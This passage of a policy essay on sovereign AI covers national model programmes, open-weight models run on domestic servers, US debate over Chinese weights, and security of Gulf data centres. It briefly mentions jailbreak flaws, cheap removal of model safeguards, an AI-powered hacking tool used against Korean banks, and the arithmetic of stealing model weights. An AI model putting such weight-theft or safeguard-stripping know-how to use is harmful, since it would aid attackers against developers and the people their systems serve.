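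*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how India focused on language. The Indian company Sarvam, with government support, builds models meant to cover the country's 22 official languages, and rural patients can use them to get medical advice over WhatsApp. American frontier models serve many of these people badly, so a weaker Indian model may be the better product. However, American companies supplied all 38,000 processors in the government's computing programme.

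The Emirates had far more money and reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad from the start of 2024. They tried to work with both American and Chinese companies until Washington restricted their chip imports in 2023 over their ties to China. They then moved closer to the United States. Joshi concludes that this made them more dependent on Washington, although their investments in American companies also gave them influence there. Their experience suggests that money can help a country negotiate access without making it independent. Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries build strength in a few areas and spread their remaining dependence among partners.

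### Britain

The British government supports both computing infrastructure and start-ups. Its Sovereign AI Unit runs a £500 million fund, and UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises investments of £1 million to £10 million and up to a million chip-hours of computing. In Korea, SK Telecom's main training run for A.X K1 used an estimated 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours, based on the run's length and the number of chips. The largest British computing award would therefore cover at most about half of that run.

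The start-ups do that work on Isambard-AI in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski calculate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain plans a £750 million national supercomputer, but not until 2030. If frontier spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would rise about 150-fold in four years.

The closest thing Britain has to a national model is Lumen Sovereign, which a London company called Cosine plans to have ready by the end of 2026. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI* reports that Cosine has raised just $8 million and will train the model from scratch on its own datasets, covering more than 30 kinds of regulated work. According to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026), Cosine will train it entirely on Isambard-AI and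 customers will run it inside their own systems. The first uses include testing cyber defences and investigating alerts about possible money laundering.

The word "frontier" in that title is hard to reconcile with the budget unless it refers only to a narrow range of tasks. Lumen Sovereign is mainly a coding model, and a good specialist model can be useful to a bank without matching a general-purpose system. The bank also gets a supplier subject to British law. Woodward and Rogoyski describe what appears to be the same project as an open-weight national model. If Cosine publishes the weights, customers will be able to keep using the model whatever happens to the company. If it only licenses them, customers will still depend on a vendor, though a small domestic one instead of a foreign one.

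Britain's effort to build AI at home still involves foreign companies. Isambard-AI's builders are proud of its open-source software, but its processors come from Nvidia and the machine from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, both American companies. The OECD records that the Sovereign AI Unit has also signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The same mixture appears in government purchasing. In December 2026 Doubleword, a British company that runs models for customers, won one of the first two contracts under a separate £180 million scheme, according to *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026). NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* lists an Nvidia open model and Nvidia software among the tools Doubleword uses. The contract could still strengthen British control over how public bodies run AI, but it would do little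 to preserve the skill of training models.

Domestic AI companies can also be sold to foreign owners. DeepMind began in London and now belongs to the American company Alphabet, so a government that backs start-ups may be supporting companies that foreign buyers later acquire. Research grants and cheap computing do not prevent this, so a government would also need a veto over sales or a publicly available copy of the weights.

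The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes spending the money instead on a national laboratory for open-source AI, which would build on what others have already published. This would cost less than training a model from scratch and would still employ British researchers. The plan's weakness is that it depends on foreign companies continuing to publish good models, which *Against Comparative Advantage* predicts they will stop doing.

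### South Korea

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to compete to develop national models. It planned to eliminate some of them at each stage. The ministry wanted models that Koreans had built from scratch, but the teams soon disagreed about what counted as "from scratch".

Naver's entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers a language model can process. The ministry eliminated Naver in January 2026 after finding that its model did not meet the independence requirement. The head of another Korean AI company had accused Upstage of building on a Chinese model, and Upstage showed its training records at a public session to rebut the charge.

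Whether the ministry was right depends on what the national model is for. Alibaba cannot take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, so using it did not put supply at risk. But Naver's engineers missed the chance to learn how to train one, and nobody in Korea could fully account for what Alibaba had put into it. The rule makes sense as a way to build expertise and establish a model's history, but it was unnecessary as protection against a cut-off and may have left the country with a weaker model.

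SK Telecom's A.X K1 passed, but it still used a good deal of foreign technology. The team trained all 519 billion parameters itself, but it used Nvidia chips and an efficient method of handling long texts that the Chinese company DeepSeek had invented and published. The method creates no dependence because nobody can withdraw a published idea, but the chips do, mainly for the next model. According to CNAS, the consortium includes Rebellions, a Korean chip designer, and its involvement may eventually reduce that dependence.

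Korea also has something to offer in return, because two Korean companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. Nvidia therefore depends on Korea as well. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) ranks Korea as "partially sovereign", ahead of Britain and the EU.

The main training run for A.X K1 was also cheap by frontier standards. If SK Telecom had rented the chips at $3 an hour each, it would have paid $5 million to $8 million. SK Telecom released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so the Seoul company could download the model now and keep it.

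### Switzerland and France

Apertus, the Swiss national model, is the clearest example of a model with a known history. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can look up what went into it. The hardware is again foreign, since the centre's Alps supercomputer is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips.

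Officials in the canton of Ticino needed to translate confidential documents, so they trained Apertus further for that task. CNAS reports that the resulting model translates such documents better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's open-weight models. This is a modest comparison, because Meta released Scout in early 2025 and stronger open-weight models have appeared since. But the canton only needed a model that was good enough for official paperwork and that it could run privately and inspect. Further training on a narrow task made up for some of Apertus's general weakness.

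France relies more on Mistral, a company that sells its models to businesses and governments. Its customers and investors cover costs that taxpayers would otherwise bear, and its models have regular users, which a fallback model would lack. Other countries also benefit by building on Mistral's models, which tie with Google's Gemma family as the second most common base for the national projects that CNAS tracks.

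Mistral still needs American technology. It is building European data centres in partnership with Nvidia, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which classes France's approach as "controlled interdependence". President Emmanuel Macron wants European governments to favour European suppliers when they buy technology, as he says the Americans and Chinese already favour their own. Guaranteed sales would help to pay for Mistral's next model. But the preference could also make a hospital buy a worse tool, unless it applied only where control mattered more than quality or the two products were about equally good.

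### Pooling the effort

If ten countries each spend $10 million on a model, the rough formula puts each of them about two years behind a frontier model that costs $1 billion. If they pooled their money, they would be about one year behind. This is the simplest argument for a joint laboratory, but the approach is limited because each further year gained would require ten times as much money.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, one of which is sharing sovereignty with other countries. The EU has gone furthest towards sharing machines. It plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five would hold fewer chips than Colossus 2, the American data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, which has about 550,000 according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The gigafactories would also be in different places,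 and training one model across distant sites is much harder than training it in a single building. Governments tend to insist on a site each, which wins political support for the project but makes it less useful for frontier training.

Negotiations also take time. If our ten countries spent a year arguing about sites and contributions, the frontier would advance and their $100 million would leave them about a year and a half behind. They would lose more than half of what they gained by pooling. *Against Comparative Advantage* therefore recommends starting with national laboratories, linking them through informal agreements and merging them later if the partners want to. Merging later could be difficult, because each laboratory will by then have its own staff, suppliers and ministers to defend it. Some mergers are already happening through the market, as when the Canadian company Cohere bought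 Germany's Aleph Alpha earlier this year.

Control is the hardest problem. Partners would have to agree on who gets computing time when chips are short, and on whether one member could stop another from using the model for weapons. In India's partnership with the United Arab Emirates, Emirati money will pay for a supercomputer in India that uses American equipment and is subject to Indian data rules. Joshi presents it as a promising example for other countries. But she also cites reports that G42, the Emirati company behind it, intends to own and operate such facilities for the governments that host them. In that case, India could enforce its data rules, but a company chaired by the Emirates' national security adviser would run the machine.

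A joint laboratory of democracies could give every member a copy of the weights as soon as training ended, so a country that left would keep the last model it had helped to train. Britain, by contrast, lost access to Galileo's encrypted signal when it left the EU because others operated the satellites. Publishing the weights would be simpler, but countries that had paid nothing could then use the model too, which would give each government a reason to let others pay. Sharing the weights only among members would preserve the incentive to contribute, but each additional copy would give thieves another place to steal them from.

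## The case for running downloaded models on domestic machines

A country can have a strong model without having trained it. Moonshot built Kimi K3 in China, but since the summer of 2026 anyone with enough storage has been able to download and keep it. Woodward and Rogoyski want every dependent state to hold such models as a fallback. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, goes further and tells companies to be "owners, not renters". A developer that can run a model this good on domestic machines may no longer have to choose between capability and security.

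A model downloaded to the Seoul company's own server would keep working through an order like the one of June 2026, and patients' notes would stay in the building. When that order took effect, businesses that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that these customers usually had no contractual remedy. Nobody abroad can alter the downloaded file either, so the results of testing the model on a thousand old discharge letters in March would still hold in October.

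The company can also adapt the model to its own work, as Airbnb has done. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assists in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement dated 24 July and signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, argues that the need for strong cyber defence is a reason to support open weights, because defenders should have models as capable as their attackers' that they can study and run themselves. It also argues that a few closed models create single points of failure, and that open weights let many researchers look for faults. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights, including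 Nvidia, AMD and Dell, which sell the hardware needed to run them.

Having a copy of a model allows only limited inspection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that information, the Seoul company could test its copy as often as it liked and still not learn where an unwanted behavior came from.

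### Foreign-made and foreign-operated

In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for American start-ups, wrote to the Trump administration about Chinese models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter accepts stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure when a company in a hostile state controls a model or operates it remotely. It opposes such rules when someone hosts or fine-tunes published weights domestically, unless the foreign developer keeps some control or remote access, or can see the data. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise distinguish depending on a foreign service from holding a file that can run under national control.

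A Qwen model is foreign-operated when used through Alibaba's service, but only foreign-made when it runs on the Seoul company's server. Running it there prevents Alibaba from controlling the service or seeing the notes, but does not remove any manipulation hidden in the model during training.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China put more weight on a model's origin. In a joint report of November 2026, they argue that a company adopting a model also takes in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". According to IANS, the committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their remaining disagreement with the start-ups is about how much danger the weights still pose, which needs to be tested.

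Many developers fall between the two cases because they rent an open model from a hosting company. The Little Tech letter predicts that most people will use the largest open models this way. If the Seoul company rented Kimi K3 from an American host, it would be free of Moonshot's control, but the host could read the notes and the US government could order the host to cut the company off. With a Korean host, Korean law would govern both the host's access to the notes and any order to stop the service.

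### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each is a number that the machine must keep in fast memory. Developers often round these numbers to half a byte each to save space, at some risk to accuracy. The weights alone then need:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs these models, holds far less than that. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip a few years ago, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 18 of them. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, and the weights would fit on five.

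Yet Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The model needs additional memory for the text it is processing for each simultaneous user, which can run to a million tokens. More chips also give faster answers, because each reads only a small part of the weights. A hospital supplier that processes short notes for a few doctors at a time might manage with a single eight-chip server, though slowly.

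Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates for a frontier cluster, given earlier, work out to roughly $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip. A small buyer would probably pay more, since it gets no bulk discount and chips are scarce.

| Installation | Memory with B300 chips | What fits | Purchase price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 0.29 terabytes | A.X K1's weights at half a byte each, with almost no working space | $30,000–50,000 | 1.3–1.8 kW |
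| 8 chips (one server) | 2.3 terabytes | Kimi K3's weights, with 0.9 terabytes to spare | $240,000–400,000 | 10–14 kW |
| 64 chips | 18.4 terabytes | Kimi K3 as its developer recommends | $1.9–3.2 million | 83–115 kW |

If the machines last four years and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 64-chip installation would cost about $600,000 to $950,000 a year, excluding staff. In the earlier insurance example, a tested fallback was worth at most 75 million won (about $50,000) a year to the company. Kimi K3 is therefore far too expensive for one medical-software firm to keep in reserve, and the company would have to use it every day or share it to justify the cost.

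A government or a domestic cloud company could help organisations share these machines. A state that spent $50 million on chips could buy 15 to 26 installations of this size and offer them to hospitals, ministries and power companies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar, and they want operators to regularly practise switching from the foreign model so that a cut-off would "degrade capability rather than remove it". They point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly advises America's own security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and keep operational control.

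The company could also settle for a smaller model. In September 2026 Mozilla compared models by the hardware they need, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model of any size scored three points below the overall leader, the best model that ran on one server scored ten below, and the best that ran on a single chip scored 23 below. Using the one-server model to avoid a larger installation would therefore mean a score about seven points lower, which may not matter for turning notes into clear Korean but could matter for spotting dangerous drug combinations.

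### Who uses open models now

Mozilla commissioned the research firm SlashData to survey more than 950 professional developers around the world. It found that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were more widely used than closed ones everywhere except Western Europe and South America. The figures include developers outside democracies. Greater China supplied about 15 per cent of a wider sample of 1,411, but leaving it out would probably lower the share using open models only slightly. Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open-source software.

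Fewer developers go on to rely on these models. Mozilla found that 51 per cent had put an open model into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed ones. Only 17 per cent of the wider sample complained that open models performed too poorly. More named the cost of computing (27 per cent), security, privacy or compliance (26 per cent), and maintenance (24 per cent). Closed services often come with security certificates that a hospital's lawyers will accept, whereas a company running an open model on its own server has to produce the evidence itself, even though privacy is supposed to be a strength of open models.

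Other counts show that open models are heavily used, but not who holds copies of them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter does not count requests that go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably overstates the share of open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. The Little Tech letter cites a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor that signed the letter. Nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American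 hosts or on their own hardware. Much of this use therefore still depends on hosts that can cut it off.

The House investigation offers the most detailed evidence because companies had to explain themselves to Congress, though the committees picked companies known or suspected to use Chinese models. DoorDash, the delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing. It could replace most of the models almost immediately, but one was so embedded in a larger system that replacing it would take an estimated six months. Even though nobody can take a downloaded model away, a company can become dependent on it by building a lot of software around how it behaves.

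### What the owner of a copy can still lose

The most obvious loss is access to later versions. The downloaded model keeps working, but newer models surpass it, and its training data doesn't cover drugs introduced after it was trained. The Seoul company can supply a current drug database and retrain the model on recent letters, but it cannot bring the model up to the level of this year's version.

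**Security fixes** may stop as well. If someone finds a trick that makes the model ignore its instructions, the developer may fix the flaw only in a version that it does not publish. Attackers can meanwhile download the same model and practise on it in private. The owner of a downloaded copy can retrain it, but needs people who know how, and also has to keep patching the software that runs it.

Permission to use a downloaded model depends on licences and governments. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Changed terms for a new version do not normally stop anyone from using an old one, but a government can still forbid its hospitals or contractors to use a model they downloaded legally.

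**The supply of chips** matters when machines wear out or demand grows. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. South Korea is not on the list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. A Brazilian hospital supplier that wants its own server may have to wait for a US licence, while a qualifying American cloud company can bring the same chips into Brazil and rent them out. The rule aims to stop chips from reaching China, but it also makes renting easier than owning in several countries that might want independence from American suppliers.

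### Washington's debate over Chinese weights

American officials spent much of 2026 considering how to restrict Chinese models. In June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Listing a company restricts what it can buy, but does not by itself stop people from downloading its models. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is on the list, and its weights are still available to download.

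Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the argument more urgent. Fortune (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model through distillation. According to Lawfare, officials reportedly considered blacklisting Moonshot and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were "on the table".

The industry mostly opposed broad restrictions. The Next Web reports that nearly 200 start-ups backed the Little Tech Association's appeal for targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Google and OpenAI joined the larger industry statement the weekend after its release, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski say that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open weights that same week. Brookings also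 published the objection that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

Supporters of restrictions have a serious security argument. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But forbidding Korean hospitals to use DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker, who had no reason to obey. Banning honest users makes more sense as protection against manipulated models or as a way to help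 American competitors.

Washington has so far chosen measures narrower than a ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had listed no company over distillation and was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the House committees made twelve recommendations, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These were still recommendations at the start of December, and American companies could generally keep using Chinese weights.

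None of this directly binds a Korean company that runs its own copy. It would affect the company if it sold software to American federal contractors or rented the model from an American host. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on published weights work only at the right chokepoints, and a hosting company is an obvious one. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that the US government might also tell allies which foreign weights they may use. It could then have power over both a dependent state's American service and its Chinese fallback.

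American open models would avoid that clash, and a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights in the summer, according to Mozilla. But Senator Cotton's office wrote in a letter that it wants foreign customers to build on American models "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". Allies may reasonably prefer to keep copies of models from both countries.

### Chinese companies that hold back

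China's government has had its own reasons to encourage free downloads. The House report cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also cites researchers at a state academy who described cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence. But once foreigners depend on the models, Chinese companies have more to gain by charging for them.

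Some Chinese developers have begun to withhold or delay their weights. Alibaba kept its latest two Qwen models closed, and Mozilla's ranking of 1 September used a separate label for weights that a developer had promised but not released. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the full weights for 27 July. An eleven-day delay hardly matters to a hospital supplier, but a six-month delay would give paying customers of the hosted service a real advantage. Zhipu has kept publishing its weights. Cloutier and colleagues counted its GLM-5.3 among the open models capable of serious work in August, and the House report describes the weights of its newest model as public in September.

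Beijing itself could also cut off the supply of Chinese models. The House report says Beijing has "reportedly considered" limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, though it had announced no general ban when the report appeared in late November. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest it might act if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. American policy could have a similar effect by preventing Chinese developers from training better models to publish. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Washington and American AI companies are cutting off the chips and distillation that Chinese developers have relied on.

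If the downloads stopped, the Seoul company would still have the last version it had saved. It would need to find another supplier before that version was no longer good enough.

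## The case for and against placing frontier data centres abroad

OpenAI has the opposite problem from the Seoul company. It owns frontier models but needs more machines to train them and serve its customers, and each large new site in the United States takes land, permits, money and a lot of electricity. It can get more capacity by building in a country that supplies these faster. The largest such project is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI plans to run its models in data centres built by a company that the Emirati national security adviser controls.

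### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, the largest of its kind outside the United States. That would be enough to run 2.8 million to 3.8 million chips at the usual power needs of a frontier cluster. Leicht thinks a coalition of democracies would need about that many to reach the frontier.

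Very little of the campus exists yet. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. On 8 December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that builders had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts and that commissioning, the testing before a site opens, was beginning. The two buildings account for 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, and neither was yet in normal service.

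G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the adviser who controls G42, is the Emirati president's brother. American companies will operate the site with G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the computing power is reserved for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. It also says the two governments will tighten checks on who these companies' customers are. Emirati ministries and businesses would buy from these companies. Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the partners, says the first gigawatt could connect all of those ministries and businesses to the world's most advanced models.

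Nvidia needs American licences to ship the chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Commerce Department's approval for G42 that November covered only the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements. Those chips would use a quarter to a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts. The campus therefore depends on further licences, including licences for the American companies, which Washington can withhold.

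*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for the chips. The promise to cut ties covers AI, but China remains one of the Emirates' largest trading partners. Inspectors can count the chips in a building fairly easily, but they would find it harder to notice a Chinese developer renting those chips through a front company. Checks on customers therefore matter more than physical security at the site.

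### What the Gulf offers

Building in the Gulf has only a small speed advantage on average, although speed is the usual argument for it. The two-month lead over the United States that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for the Emirates is worth about $90 million on a 100-megawatt site, less than 1 per cent of the site's lifetime value. The campus's first buildings were finished almost 19 months after the unveiling, roughly in line with their 22-month schedule.

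Averages may not show what matters most to OpenAI, which wants sites ten times that size. If an American utility needed an extra year to connect a gigawatt, the delay would cost about $5.5 billion at the same rate. Emirati money also pays for construction that the developer would otherwise have to finance. But the Emirates' electricity supply is limited too. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

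Supporters also expect the project to bring the host closer to the United States. In 2025 OpenAI launched a programme that offered foreign governments "democratic AI rails" as an alternative to authoritarian versions of the technology. The Emirates now depend on American chips, software and models, so they have good reason to keep the US government happy. That makes them a more reliable partner without making them more democratic, and they would have less reason to cooperate if they could buy comparable chips elsewhere.

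David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that if the United States refused to supply the Gulf states, China's Huawei would do so instead. Huawei could not have met the Gulf's demand at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers, while the United Arab Emirates was discussing a supply of 500,000 a year. Sacks's argument is stronger as a forecast, because a country whose ministries already rely on American models will be slow to switch once Huawei has enough chips to export.

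### Aschenbrenner's objection and RAND's five levels

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case against placing frontier data centres in Gulf dictatorships. He expected the clusters then being planned to train AI more capable than people, and compared building them in the Gulf to running the Manhattan Project there. He warned that the hosts might steal the model weights and pass them to China, or seize the machines when the AI race became close. Even an unspoken threat to do so would give them power over the United States, as oil had in the 1970s. He thought America had enough natural gas to power the clusters at home if it relaxed its permitting rules and climate commitments.

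His essays were about training and came out a year before the Abu Dhabi announcement. How far they apply to the campus depends partly on what OpenAI does there and partly on how well it can protect its model weights from the data centre's owners.

RAND, an American research organisation, set out a scale for the second question in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, then sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level for each.

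| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whatever looks easy | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
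| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

None of the levels guarantees security. RAND says one could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most of these operations.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading companies at about SL3. In a talk called *Security*, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart gave a slightly lower estimate, saying that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps some early work on SL4. Both are outsiders' judgements that nobody can check, because companies do not publish enough detail. By either estimate, no company has reached a level meant to stop a state, which is the point that matters for Abu Dhabi.

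The essay credits Anthropic with some measures at or near SL4, including a limit on how fast data can leave its network. Such a limit works because weights are large. A thief could copy a model the size of Kimi K3, about 1.4 terabytes, in about three hours at 1 gigabit a second, but would need 13 days at 10 megabits a second, which gives defenders time to notice. The essay also lists several lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In April, for instance, an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, which is much less serious than taking its weights.

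Limiting network traffic does little to stop someone inside the building from copying a 1.4-terabyte model file onto a drive the size of a phone. The developer can encrypt the file and use confidential computing to protect it while it runs. But a host state can vet and recruit the electricians, delay a shipment to tamper with it, or order the landlord to open a door. Some of the highest-level protections have to be designed into a building years before it opens, so the developer needs the landlord's help from the start.

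Keeping data centres at home does not stop a foreign intelligence service from attacking them over the internet, though. If China can already steal a model from a data centre in Texas, another copy in Abu Dhabi adds less danger than Aschenbrenner feared. The added risk grows as security at home improves, because the foreign site then becomes the easier target.

### Seizure and quieter pressure

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that undemocratic governments with large data centres on their soil could in principle seize them and use the AI inside for their own ends. He worried about this less than about China, because those countries can run frontier models but cannot develop them.

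A government that seized the campus would get chips it could use for years, but no spare parts, no new models and probably no more licences. It might not get a working model either, if the operators could erase the keys that unlock the weights in time. The Emirates would also be confronting the country whose troops help defend them. Seizure therefore seems unlikely unless the government thought one powerful model was worth more than the alliance.

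Pressure short of seizure is easier to apply and more plausible. The host could delay the permit for the next building, raise the price of power, or ask to see what certain customers are doing. A developer with a tenth of its capacity in one country can refuse such requests, but would find refusing much harder with half of its capacity there. The Emirates face similar pressure from Washington, which controls the chips, so each side has some protection against the other while the campus is still growing. Once the campus is full, the Emirates have less need of the next chip shipment, and their bargaining position improves.

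### The strikes of 2026

The first attack on data centres in the Gulf came from a neighbouring country, rather than from the host country, which was Aschenbrenner's concern. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that have American bases. On 1 March, objects hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and caused "sparks and fire", 404 Media reported. About 60 Amazon cloud services went down in the region.

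Amazon later confirmed direct hits on two of its sites in the Emirates and damage to one in Bahrain from a drone that struck nearby. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services in the region had outages. EnterpriseAM reported in the first days that Amazon's main storage service was starting to accept new data but could not reliably retrieve data stored before the strikes. A key database service was also down.

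The damage lasted far longer than the "at least a day" that Amazon first suggested:

- In late March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain sites again, and Amazon repeated its advice to move work elsewhere, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.
- In April, Bahrain lost a second group of data centres, which took the whole region offline.
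- On 30 April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported. It had stopped billing affected customers, Tom's Hardware noted.
- On 15 September, Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

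A zone is a group of data centres far enough from other zones that a fire or power cut should not spread between them. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that the damage there exceeded what this design could withstand. Engineers had planned for accidents, which rarely hit two sites at once, but an enemy can deliberately attack several. Most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying surviving data to other regions. Those who had stored all their data in one place, perhaps to keep it within the country, were the most exposed.

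Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and said it had hit Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). In March Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that American policy is to blame because it first made hosting these sites a test of loyalty and then also put them to military use.

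In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) proposes housing civilian and military computing in separate buildings, under separate legal entities. This would strengthen a data centre's claim to protection under the laws of war, though an attacker might ignore it. OpenAI would also struggle to look like a civilian company in Abu Dhabi after agreeing in May to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

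Stargate UAE is an obvious next target. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the site, and two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The American presence makes an Iranian missile strike more likely, although it also makes it unlikely that the UAE would seize the site.

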